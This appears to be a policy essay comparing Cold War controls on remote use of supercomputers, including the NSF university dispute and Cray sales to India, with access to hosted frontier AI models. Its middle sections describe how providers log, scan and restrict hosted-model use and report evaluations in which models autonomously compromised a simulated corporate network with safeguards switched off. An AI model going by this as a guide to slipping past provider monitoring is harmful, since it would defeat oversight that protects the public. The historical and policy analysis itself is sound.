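# Controls on remote use of supercomputers and their lessons for access to frontier AI models

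## Export controls, supercomputers and hosted AI models: the background

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreigners, and on what terms. They apply to weapons and to dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses. In the 1980s and 1990s, high performance computers (HPCs) were a particular problem for these controls. An HPC is any computer above a performance level that the export rules set, and the most powerful HPCs are supercomputers.

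The United States could refuse to export a supercomputer. From the mid-1980s, it also tried letting some foreign users run programs on American supercomputers if they agreed to be vetted, kept to approved uses, and accepted logging and inspections.

Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar choice. Their strongest models stay on company servers, and customers around the world use them over the internet. Some of these models can break into hardened computer networks without human help. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Juan Tapiador's blog post *Export controls on strategic computing* (3OHA, 2026) pointed out the resemblance to the old computer controls almost at once.

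So regulators have once before let foreigners use a dangerous general-purpose tool under supervision. Learning from that experience means finding out, for each episode, what the rules required, what vendors, users and officials did, and what is known about the effect. These can differ a good deal, since a rule may require logs that nobody reads, and reading a log may still not reveal a weapons calculation.

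### How an export licence works

Most American controls on dual-use products are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces the EAR. It was called the Bureau of Export Administration before 2002. The regulations also cover some less sensitive military items and purely commercial products with no obvious military use (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020).

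Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, which sorts products into numbered classes by their technical characteristics. A chart then shows which classes need a licence for which countries. Next, the exporter checks the government's lists of people and organisations that may not receive American goods, or may receive them only under licence. Finally, the exporter considers how the item will be used. A computer that could be sent to a weather office without a licence may need one if the buyer designs missiles. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter who "knows" that an otherwise exempt shipment will serve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons work in certain countries must still apply for a licence.

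The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the chapter of the EAR on applications, describes how officials review them. They examine the item, the stated use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, with Energy looking mainly at nuclear risks. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond in time is treated as having no objection. If they disagree, the case can go through three interagency bodies and up to the President. The bureau may also order a pre-licence check to establish who the recipient is and whether the application is truthful. If the foreign government or the buyer prevents the check, officials take that into account.

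An approved licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. It is void from the start if the applicant lied, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can revoke it without notice. The bureau can also attach conditions. For example, it used to write in bans on use by nationals of embargoed countries and on resale without permission. It later stopped stating these bans because a licence that does not mention such use or resale does not authorise it. For powerful computers, the conditions expanded into a separate document, the Security Safeguard Plan, in which the user agreed to rules on permitted uses, users, logs and inspections.

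Under such conditions, the government has the most leverage before it approves the sale, but the computer runs for years afterwards and has to be monitored throughout.

A licence refusal also achieves little if an ally will sell the same thing. Western states dealt with this problem for exports to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, founded in 1949 and based in Paris. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes its main tools as a common list of controlled goods, frequent consultation and the power to veto a member's export. CoCom ended in 1994 because, after the Cold War, its members could no longer agree on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has no veto and leaves each decision to the exporting country.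 CoCom had never covered sales to non-communist countries, so in 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main producers of supercomputers, made their own agreement to cover supercomputer sales to those countries.

### Why a general-purpose machine worried governments

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, summarised the official case for the controls in *Export Controls* (1998). The executive branch had identified uses for high performance computing in nuclear weapons programmes, code-breaking and code-making, conventional weapons and military operations. Another concern was submarine detection, which requires a great deal of computation to pick out a faint signal from ocean noise, as does searching for the key to a cipher.

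Nuclear weapons were the gravest concern, although a country does not need a supercomputer to build an atomic bomb. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the designers of the first ones used slide rules. Supercomputers matter for later, more sophisticated designs because they can simulate an explosion. But a useful simulation also needs program codes and data that come partly from real tests, and few countries have those. Supercomputers were therefore most useful to countries that had already tested weapons, which could then carry out fewer tests, or none, and hide their progress.

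The same computers forecast the weather, modelled car crashes, searched for oil and helped design drugs. In the paper *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), a group of American and Russian computer specialists, tried to sort these uses by risk. Astronomy and drug design had little direct military value, while undersea surveillance and cryptography had great military value and not much economic value. The hard cases in between were combustion, fusion, airflow around vehicles, new materials and semiconductor design. Russia's economy needed many of these, but its armed forces might need them too.

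GAO found that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had not worked out how particular countries of concern might use HPCs for military purposes, or at what performance levels. This was a serious gap, because a list of what fast computers can do is not enough to justify a control. A Stanford study from the same year, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out the policy's three premises: that some important military problems cannot be solved properly without such computers, that some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems, and that the computers have features that make control workable. The control is justified only if all three are true.

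Until 2006, regulators set the threshold for controls in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, which GAO defines as a computer's "composite theoretical performance". The figure comes from the hardware's design, so nobody has to time the machine on a real task. That made it convenient for a licensing office but a rough guide to usefulness. Goodman and colleagues point out that a fast processor sits idle if memory and storage cannot feed it data, and that a better compiler (the software that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions) could by itself double a program's speed. Thresholds also became outdated quickly: in 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence above 195 MTOPS, but by 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000. An MTOPS rating also gives no information about what the owner intends to compute.

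### Using a computer from a distance

Unlike a machine tool, a computer can be used without being delivered to the user. With an account and a network connection, a user can send a program and its data to a machine in another country and receive the results when the run finishes. No hardware crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

This worried officials, but it could also help them. Goodman and colleagues judged that the arrangement least open to misuse was a government-run computer in the United States or another NATO country, which foreigners would use on site or remotely. The owner could guard the hardware against copying and cut off access in a crisis. But they noted that it was difficult to monitor programs as they ran and to tell one application from another.

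Their paper divides the available safeguards into "hard" controls, which are meant to prevent misuse, and "soft" controls, which are meant to detect it afterwards, mainly through records. Hard controls include keeping people out of the machine room, restricting passwords and allowing only approved programs. For the records, a computer can log who ran which program, for how long, and how heavily it used the processor and storage. Goodman and colleagues thought these logs were very useful for getting a general picture of how a system was being used, but not sufficient to identify the larger problem a program was solving. For example, a reviewer cannot tell from processor time whether an airflow calculation is for a lorry or a missile.

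### What a hosted model is

A modern AI model consists largely of weights, the many billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep them on their own or a partner's servers and sell remote access to the model, which is then called "hosted". GPT-6 Astra, for example, is available through the ChatGPT app, OpenAI's API, and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon.

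An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another over a network. Typically, the customer's software sends the request, any accompanying documents, the name of the model and a secret key that identifies the account. The provider's computers check the key, run the model on the text and send back the output. When the model works as an agent, the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times. The model outputs a command, the customer's software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to produce its next output.

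All of this text passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can record the account, the time, the requests, the replies and any reasoning the model writes out. It can also scan the text automatically, refuse a request or close the account. The provider cannot see what the customer does with an answer, and a key identifies only the account, which may tell the provider little about the person using it. Providers do treat accounts differently. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and has widened its monitoring of them. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its refusals for users the company has flagged.

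The provider is therefore in much the same position as the owner of a supercomputer with remote users. Its task is easier in one respect, because a request in plain English is usually easier to interpret than a numerical program, but it has far more to keep track of. When Goodman and colleagues wrote, Cray Research, the best-known supercomputer maker, had just over 300 of its main machines installed, few enough to track individually. OpenAI, by contrast, offered GPT-6 Astra to every paying ChatGPT subscriber.

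None of these controls works once the weights are published, because anyone who downloads them can run the model unobserved. How much a provider's restrictions achieve therefore depends partly on how good the open-weight alternatives are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found in its internal evaluations in 2025 that open-weight models lagged the leading ones by 6 to 10 months. Later AISI results show narrower gaps, but the institute warns that these do not predict whether open-weight models will match the 2026 jump in ability.

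### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would allow severe harm if someone misused it or if the model did it unprompted. Developers look for such capabilities especially in biology, chemistry and computer security. A capability can be dangerous even if most customers use it legitimately. For example, a model that finds security holes is valuable to the people who repair them.

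Developers need a more exact definition to test against. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's definition of "Critical" cyber capability, which a model can meet in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model that meets the second criterion supplies much of the expertise needed, whereas a foreign weapons designer who obtained time on a Cray supercomputer still had to bring the codes, the data and the expertise.

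The clearest recent example is a test that AISI reported on 1 December 2026. AISI measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. Its latest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a well-secured company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range contains no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI needed five months to prepare it. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs succeeded, as did all 11 that GPT-6 Astra completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April a model completed, for the first time, the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

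The range had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI still considers the results to support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. It tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. The gap between the two depends on how well the safeguards work and whom the provider allows to use the models without them.

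## Soviet-bloc scientists and American university supercomputers, 1984–1986

In the early 1980s the United States would not sell supercomputers to communist countries, but it had no rule against scientists from those countries using them on American soil. This became awkward in 1984, when American diplomats persuaded Japan to attach such a rule to its exports.

On 16 March 1984, senior US officials from several agencies decided to ask Japan, the other main producer of supercomputers, to help keep the machines from the countries that CoCom restricted. These "proscribed" countries were the Soviet Union, its Warsaw Pact allies, China and a few others. The officials reasoned that a ban on sales would achieve little if a Soviet scientist could travel to a third country and run a military program there. Japan agreed that foreign sales should carry a clause denying access to nationals of proscribed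 countries. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a declassified set of papers from August 1985, shows that West Germany also took part and that officials treated the arrangement's existence as classified.

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how the arrangement worked. For seven years the two governments coordinated exports of about ten named computers, the fastest on the market. A new model came under control if it exceeded 100 million floating-point operations (the arithmetic of scientific calculation) per second. The Commerce Department published no regulations and settled the definition and the safeguards informally with the few manufacturers, sale by sale. Safeguards could include round-the-clock surveillance, limits on who could enter, and software that audited the computer's activity records. Manufacturers came to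 see the decisions as arbitrary and suspected that their Japanese rivals were treated more leniently. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list of names with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and each gained 30 days to review the other's licence applications.

Japan also applied the principle at home. By August 1985, according to the State Department papers, it had refused three dozen visa applications on these grounds. The United States had done nothing comparable. When the subject came up in the talks, American negotiators said they were reviewing the matter and planned to act soon.

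### The clause in the university contracts

Early in 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American basic research, announced $200 million for four national centres that would give many more researchers access to supercomputers. Three would be at Cornell, the University of Illinois and the University of California in San Diego. A consortium of 12 universities would run the fourth, the John von Neumann Center, near Princeton. Thousands of researchers would use the centres, all for unclassified work.

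The universities learned of the security problem from their contracts. Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* reported in September 1985 that NSF knew other agencies were drafting a national policy and decided on its own to add a restriction to the agreements barring citizens of Warsaw Pact countries and China from the supercomputers. But in the newspaper report *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985), NSF officials said the Defense Department had suggested the wording.

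University administrators refused to sign, and NSF then proposed a vaguer clause that required each centre to follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. Accounts differ on which centres accepted which wording. In July, NSF officials said San Diego was the only university that had accepted the Defense Department's wording, in a contract that a private company had negotiated for it. In September, Physics Today reported that San Diego and the von Neumann Center had accepted the vaguer clause, with von Neumann reserving the right to withdraw, and that NSF had dropped the clause for Illinois and Cornell. By December, the magazine was reporting that every contract contained a reminder of the coming policy. On each of these accounts, the outright ban was removed from at least three of the four contracts before any centre had to apply it.

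The government also had little legal power over the universities. Arthur Kusinski, a lawyer at NSF, told Physics Today that a university which disliked the policy could change its rules, leave the programme or pay for its own supercomputer. If it paid for its own, the government could do little about who used it except refuse or restrict visas. Export law already kept foreign visitors from obtaining controlled technical data, a principle that officials later developed into the rules on deemed exports. But a visitor who ran a program on a supercomputer didn't necessarily obtain any such data.

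At least 17 supercomputers outside the four centres were already open to academic users in the United States, with no restrictions on foreigners. An Eastern European scientist was using a Cray at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado to study comets. Companies such as Boeing also sold computer time to outside customers. Kusinski thought that foreign citizens with NSF grants could probably buy it, a loophole that any policy would have to close.

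### Three ways to handle foreign users

William Schneider, the under secretary of state who chaired the interagency group, called a meeting for 12 August 1985 to settle on a position. His staff's options paper counted 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide, excluding those at the Defense Department. Of these, 65 were in the United States: 29 at government sites, 30 in the private sector and six at universities. Most companies reserved their machines for their own use, but any customer could lease time on two of the private machines.

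The paper also stated that scientists from proscribed countries had already received "hundreds of hours" on American supercomputers, because no policy prevented it. A supercomputer of the time could solve in a day a problem that would take the largest conventional computer months or years, so a few hundred hours could have been a great deal of computing. But the paper did not break the figure down by person, project or year. It said only that "some" believed the time would have been enough for significant military or intelligence work. Kusinski thought the danger was exaggerated. He argued that few such scientists entered the country, that fewer still used a supercomputer, and that those who did got very little time because it was scarce and costly.

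For university and private machines, the officials considered three policies. One was a strict ban, which officials would enforce by refusing visas or writing restrictions into them. This matched what Japan did and what exporters demanded of foreign buyers, and it seemed to offer the most protection. It also left enforcement to the government, and the officials expected it to affect few people. But communist governments might retaliate against American scientists working in their countries, harmless joint research would stop, and the FBI and the immigration service would have more people to watch. The ban might also fail, especially at commercial services that knew much less about their customers than a university knew about its researchers.

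A ban with exceptions would let the government admit particular scientists case by case. Universities would like this better, but officials would have to judge every case, and the centres would still do much of the paperwork and enforcement. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of controls on technology exports, told Physics Today that he had "serious doubts" about the government's ability to administer exceptions meaningfully (*APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*, December 1985).

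Monitored access, which the paper called "indirect access", would let scientists from proscribed countries use the computers for basic research that posed no security threat. The managers of each computer would screen the programs and enforce the monitoring. Joint research could continue. The centres, and perhaps the government, would also learn more about what these users were computing. But the officials expected monitored access to need a complicated bureaucracy and to carry a higher risk of diversion to military use than a ban.

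They also foresaw that centre managers would almost certainly have to make the decisions on access, and would not welcome the task. A manager would have to decide whether a project was harmless, check that the program matched the description, and monitor users who might be hundreds of miles away. That work requires people who understand both the science and the machine. *Supercomputers Government Plans and Policies* (1986), a background paper for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, found that seven new federal and university centres were about to compete for the few people who could even run the machines.

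The arrangement with Japan was another reason to prefer a strict ban to monitoring, however well monitoring might work. The officials wrote that if Soviet-bloc scientists could easily get supervised time in the United States, it would be "impossible" to keep demanding their complete exclusion from American machines sold abroad. They saw the same drawback in a ban with exceptions.

The meeting decided less than Schneider had hoped. Most agencies wanted a strict ban for computers that the government owned and ran. The Department of Energy and the White House science office disagreed, saying that nobody had briefed them on the threat and that the facts were not well developed. Others pointed out that Energy had helped negotiate the agreement with Japan. Schneider agreed to wait until both had visited Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. For all other machines, including those at the NSF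 centres, a team would visit universities, present the strict ban as a starting point for discussion, and report back in September.

### Why nobody could guard the terminals

While the larger question remained open, the working group proposed voluntary precautions for supercomputer centres. Centres would physically protect the computer, its software and the on-site terminals, and secure every terminal that remote users connected from. They would also give every user a password and divide access into compartments.

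NSF accepted everything except the protection of remote terminals, which it called impracticable because there were so many. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that a single Energy Department network, built for fusion research, had more than 4,000 users at 100 locations, some of whom dialled in over commercial telephone lines. NSF planned to connect its own centres to 50 or 60 campuses in the first phase of a new network. Protecting the terminals would have meant securing thousands of offices and laboratories that belonged to other institutions.

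NSF proposed instead protecting the "front-end" computers, the smaller machines that handle users' connections and pass their jobs to the supercomputer. If remote users can reach the supercomputer only through these machines, a centre can concentrate its checks on a few computers under its own control. The other agencies did not immediately adopt the idea, but they asked the working group to think again about terminals. A front-end check verifies an account rather than a person, so it cannot detect someone using a colleague's password.

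A draft policy for government-owned machines, attached to the options paper, would have gone further by forbidding any deliberate or direct connection to networks whose subscribers included proscribed countries. Compliance would have been hard to guarantee because research networks were already connecting to one another. BITNET, which linked more than 100 American campuses and research institutions, had connections to a European academic network and to Japan.

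### Would monitoring have deterred military work?

Schneider's staff wrote in the options paper that there seemed to be agreement that scientists from proscribed countries were unlikely to run military or intelligence work on American supercomputers if they had reason to think someone would monitor it. Without monitoring, the staff wrote, they might take the chance, provided the work was important, needed a supercomputer and carried little risk of detection. This claim matters for any scheme of supervised access.

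The paper offers no evidence for this and mentions no case in which monitoring had caught or deterred anyone. *Curb on Campus Computers* (Sanger, 1985) does give the claim some support from the other side of the dispute, reporting that academics who opposed the ban doubted that Soviet scientists would reveal key military projects by running them in the United States. Their reasoning is plausible because weapons code contains information about the weapon. A Soviet laboratory that ran such code on an American computer would risk revealing its secrets to the computer's owner, even if the owner took no action against the scientist involved.

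In a five-page letter to Schneider on 27 September 1985, which Physics Today described in detail, NSF director Erich Bloch proposed safeguards instead of a ban. Staff would keep the machines in locked rooms and watch them around the clock. Each user would need an identification number and a password, and would be told that computer time was only for the research in the approved proposal. NSF would receive lists of all users and make them available to intelligence agencies. The centres planned to record use of each machine by the millisecond and send reports to NSF and to the scientist in charge of each project.

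Bloch considered break-ins a minor threat. He was more concerned about authorized users misusing the computer, and he expected their colleagues to notice. Most computer time would go to projects that had passed peer review. If one member of a team used more hours than the work or the results justified, he wrote, this would "quickly attract attention", and American scientists would be especially alert if that person came from the Soviet bloc.

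This might well have worked against long runs of a weapons code, because the missing hours would be hard to explain. It would have been much less effective against a short calculation that fitted within a scientist's allowance, because processor time does not show what a program is for. NSF also planned to give industrial users small blocks of time without peer review, which would leave no reviewed proposal to compare with the hours used.

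Scientists could do some militarily useful work without concealing it. Pentagon officials told Sanger that Soviet scientists had privately asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the atmospheric disaster that might follow a nuclear war. This was a respectable scientific subject, but Donald Goldstein of the Defense Department saw "an obvious spillover" into calculating the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target. Monitoring would only have confirmed that the scientists were running the model they had described. Visitors could also, without breaking any rule, gain experience with supercomputers and develop general methods of calculation, which intelligence officials worried they could later use for weapons at home.

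The deterrence claim covers neither of these cases, because it refers only to "production work on direct military or intelligence applications". The claim is reasonable for that work, as long as the centre knows who the user is. The officials did not treat deterrence as complete, since they listed the greater risk of diversion among the arguments against monitored access.

### Academic freedom and the Pentagon's reply

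The universities objected to both the ban and the job of enforcing it. They had faced a similar demand in early 1982, when the State Department placed restrictions on Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert due to visit Stanford. Stanford refused to enforce them and cancelled the visit, arguing that the government could not let Umnov into the country and then expect a university to follow him around. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) documents a comparable dispute at the University of Minnesota over Qi Yulu, a Chinese scholar interested in software. After these individual cases, the supercomputer plan was the first attempt at a general rule keeping foreigners away from unclassified research equipment.

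On 3 November 1985 the council of the American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for American physicists, issued a statement against the plan. The council accepted that the government may classify information essential to national defence. But it argued that universities must be free to choose their staff and students on academic grounds when work is unclassified, and that the government should not decide who can use the equipment. It called the plan "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom" and warned that it would in time weaken the country's technological lead.

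Bryen argued that the existing position made no sense. If the United States refused to sell the Soviet bloc a supercomputer but let its scientists use one in America, he said in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*, "you have lost the whole export-control battle in one swoop". He also regarded universities as targets for espionage, and claimed that visiting scientists who looked like genuine researchers were often on intelligence missions. *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, similarly complained that the Soviet Union had sent mainly scientists to American research centres, to study technology with possible uses in weapons.

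Bryen's comparison with exports is persuasive for supercomputers, because their value lies in what they compute and a remote user can get the same answer as an owner. But the comparison would also justify limits on much other university equipment that the United States would not ship to Moscow. Robert Park, who ran the APS's public affairs office, asked in Physics Today's *Supercomputer access* (1986) whether the government would next decide who could use the machines that grow thin crystal layers for electronics, or hundreds of other banned items. John Connolly, who directed NSF's supercomputing office, noted that people were already asking about limits on foreigners at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory, and at biotechnology centres. To justify restricting only supercomputers, the Pentagon needed to show that they were more dangerous than the other equipment. The Energy Department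 and the White House science office had said in August that nobody had yet shown them the threat.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the problem. Connolly had the State Department check the names of 700 scientists who led NSF projects, and it found two whom the policy might exclude, both Czech citizens. He called it "at most" a 1% problem and thought it senseless to endanger the programme for so little. His check left out the students and junior researchers who worked under those 700, and they were a large part of the concern. But a small number of foreign users supports either policy, because a ban would do little harm to science, as the options paper observed, and close supervision of so few people would be manageable.

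Howard Greyber, a physicist at the Defense Department, defended a ban in a letter printed with Park's reply. He argued that universities relied partly on public money and owed something to the elected government in return. He would have barred Soviet-bloc scientists from using the supercomputers directly until the international situation changed drastically, but an American could have run a Soviet calculation in basic research for them if it was interesting enough. This would have put a knowledgeable person between the foreign scientist and the machine, but the American would still have had to understand the program well enough to know its purpose.

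### What became of the ban

In the autumn of 1985, *U.S. Reverses Policy On Research Rules* (Menn, 1985) reported that the White House would not restrict the spread of unclassified government-funded research. This reversed a recent trend towards reviewing such research before publication. The White House appeared to be siding with the universities, but its policy covered research results, while the supercomputer dispute was about the use of a machine. The interagency group carried on, and in December its members were still choosing between Bloch's safeguards and tighter controls. Physics Today expected a presidential directive if they chose the tighter controls.

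By May 1986 the Pentagon itself was divided. Donald Hicks, its head of research and engineering, told a meeting of defence officials and universities that he was sceptical of the need for a ban without exceptions. Park reported this in Physics Today and remarked that Hicks was not generally thought soft on academic scientists. It is unclear whether President Reagan ever signed a directive on university supercomputers, or how the centres treated Soviet-bloc scientists after May 1986. The centre directors had agreed to introduce the measures in Bloch's letter, but an agreement to keep logs does not establish that anyone used them to check on foreign users.

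NSF now restricts who may use the computers it supports. In October 2025, ACCESS, its programme for giving researchers computing time, announced that users must not be associated with state sponsors of terrorism or with organisations on several government lists, including the Entity List in the export regulations (ACCESS, 2025). The clause that the universities rejected in 1985 applied instead to all citizens of certain countries.

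## Two Cray supercomputers for India, 1985–1993

While American officials argued over foreign scientists at American universities, India asked to buy a supercomputer. Supervision was harder to arrange because the machine would be in another country, under another government's laws. India eventually received one Cray, for weather forecasting, largely on American terms. It agreed to buy a second, for a research institute in Bangalore, but withdrew after two years of argument in Washington over safeguards.

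Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi made the first request to President Reagan in 1985, over tea in a New York hotel. The story comes from a memoir by Jagadish Shukla, the Indian-born meteorologist who later set up the computer. In *Truth bombs about climate change*, a review of the memoir, Modi (2025) writes that Reagan agreed although his National Security Council and other agencies tried to dissuade him.

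India wanted the computer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Slower machines needed more than 150 hours, by which time most of the forecast period would have passed. But American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. They also feared that India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, would use the computer for military work, including the design of nuclear weapons.

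### The bargain over the weather computer

The United States at first wanted Americans to operate the computer and be free to inspect it without warning. India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. After a year of deadlock, negotiators in New Delhi reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. They kept the terms secret, but The Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that the Americans had dropped both demands. Sources close to the talks told Reuters that each side had conceded more than its instructions allowed and had gone home to consult.

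India had also shown interest in a Japanese supercomputer, but this gave it less bargaining power than it might have, because the United States and Japan were already coordinating their supercomputer exports and had agreed in November on ground rules for competing over this sale.

Defence officials in Washington still opposed the deal, but Reagan accepted it. In a letter delivered to Gandhi on 25 March 1987, he called the agreements a "satisfactory base" for the export (National Security Archive, 1987). India had asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24, but Washington then offered only the smaller, single-processor XMP-14.

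The substitution limited how much computing India could do, for weather or for weapons, but did much less to protect the technology. A minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that the XMP-14 contained "exactly the same technology" as the larger model and had identical processors (*Written Answers to Questions*, 1987). Anyone who wanted to copy a Cray processor could therefore have learned as much from either machine.

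Gandhi accepted the offer in October 1987 and said in his reply to Reagan that he hoped the model would be "upgraded quickly" (National Security Archive, 1987). The two governments signed two agreements that month, one covering the sale and the other setting guidelines for future computer exports to India. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, Cray had previously sold the XMP-14 only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. India therefore had some reason to think the first purchase would make the next one easier.

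### Supervision at the forecasting centre

India's government disclosed little about the conditions. In March 1988 a minister said only that they concerned the computer's security and end use, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1988). Another minister later told the Rajya Sabha that India had signed purchase and maintenance contracts with Cray on 5 May 1988. The National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) dedicated the machine on 25 March 1989.

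Shukla gives the fullest account of the supervision. According to ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*, which retells his account, high fences and layers of guards with rifles surrounded the building. Only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room, except for Shukla, who was working in the United States but was not yet a citizen. He ran Indian weather data through the machine and acted as the link between Cray's staff and the Indian researchers.

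This is hard to reconcile with the report that the United States had stopped insisting on American operators. Shukla was recalling events from decades earlier, while the 1986 report relied on what people believed about a secret text. The two accounts could both be right, because if Cray's staff maintained the computer and Indians could not enter the room, Americans physically controlled it whether or not the agreement called them operators. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* (1996) that the machine remained under direct American security until 1994.

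Fences and a locked room could not control what people computed. The best evidence that anyone enforced the end-use condition is a May 1992 Times of India story, which the Washington Post report *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) summarises. The story said that Indian aeronautical engineers had asked to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been turned away. The Indian press presented this as American high-handedness, so it had no obvious motive to overstate how well the safeguards worked.

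The United States was helping India with the combat aircraft. In the letter approving the computer, Reagan had told Gandhi that the Defense Department had finished reviewing which technologies it could release for that project. So Washington did not necessarily want to stop the engineers' work on the aircraft. But the computer was for weather, and projects outside that purpose didn't qualify.

Cray cited the incident as proof that its safeguards worked. The incident does suggest that people who openly asked to do military work could not get time. It would have been much harder to stop an engineer who had a forecaster's password and a program labelled as atmospheric research. Supervisors might have caught such a person by reading usage logs or examining programs, but none of the accounts describes anyone doing either at the centre.

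*C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* (Ahmed, 1997) reports that the centre was still paying Cray 25 million rupees a year for maintenance under the original deal. Cray said a replacement would cost slightly less than two years of these payments. Shukla thought India had paid full price for "a very ordinary computer". But Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a former senior economic official, told the same audience that India had needed such a computer to move beyond its earlier, unreliable statistical forecasts.

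### The computer that never reached Bangalore

Cray built the second machine, No. 1205, in about 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science. It was also from the X-MP family and cost $10 million. The institute was much harder to supervise than a weather centre because its ordinary research included subjects relevant to missiles.

Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, argued against the sale in The Washington Post (1990). He wrote that the institute and another proposed Indian buyer were studying stresses on rocket bodies and combustion at supersonic speeds. India's first intermediate-range missile, launched in 1989, had used a solid-fuel first stage from the civilian space programme, so space research could also serve the missile programme. The CIA director had also told Congress that India appeared to be working on a hydrogen bomb.

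Supporters of the sale proposed security plans that would let American inspectors visit and check who had used the computer and for what. Milhollin doubted that inspectors could tell what a calculation was for, because airflow calculations for an aircraft and for a missile are basically the same. His main example was Embraer, a Brazilian aircraft maker that also wanted an American supercomputer.

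He also objected that inspection was expensive and that India might not keep its word. Several visits a year to Embraer would soon cost more than the profit on a $400,000 sale, though this argument is weaker for a $10 million computer. India had promised to use plutonium from two American-supplied reactors only for peaceful purposes, and was now threatening to declare the material free for use in weapons. An American inspector could enter the Bangalore institute only as long as India allowed it.

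By Milhollin's account, the Commerce, State and Defense Departments favoured selling supercomputers to India, Israel and Brazil, although Defense had vetoed every such sale under Reagan. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency resisted with help from the Energy Department. India met none of the five criteria for buyers in the Commerce Department's own rules, which included membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspection of all nuclear activities.

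At one point the United States proposed stationing Cray representatives at the institute to make sure nobody used the computer for weapons. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) reports that India balked. India had accepted Cray staff at the forecasting centre, where they would mostly have seen weather models. At Bangalore they could have watched some of the country's rocket research, so supervision strict enough to reassure the United States would also have let Americans see work that India had reason to keep private.

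India withdrew in December 1992, before the Bush administration had settled the dispute, so the delay ended the sale without anyone deciding to refuse it. Cray could not find another buyer, because the design was 11 years old and the same money would buy a newer machine. In March 1993 No. 1205 was in Cray's Wisconsin factory with its outer panels removed, and engineers were using it to test spare parts.

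*Us Security Clampdown A Virus For Computer Majors* (Ahmed and Mazumdar, 1998) says instead that Cray abandoned the sale because of an American performance ceiling of 900 MTOPS in 1991, which the government withdrew two years later. Auerbach's account is probably more reliable, because he wrote within months of the withdrawal and interviewed people involved.

### PARAM and the cost of refusal

By then the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), an Indian government body, had built a family of supercomputers called PARAM by linking up to 256 small processors that worked on parts of a problem at the same time. Lisa Kjaer, who handled international trade for Cray in Washington, told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair a "horror story" for both business and non-proliferation.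 India could use PARAM in its nuclear programme without supervision, and could sell it to countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya.

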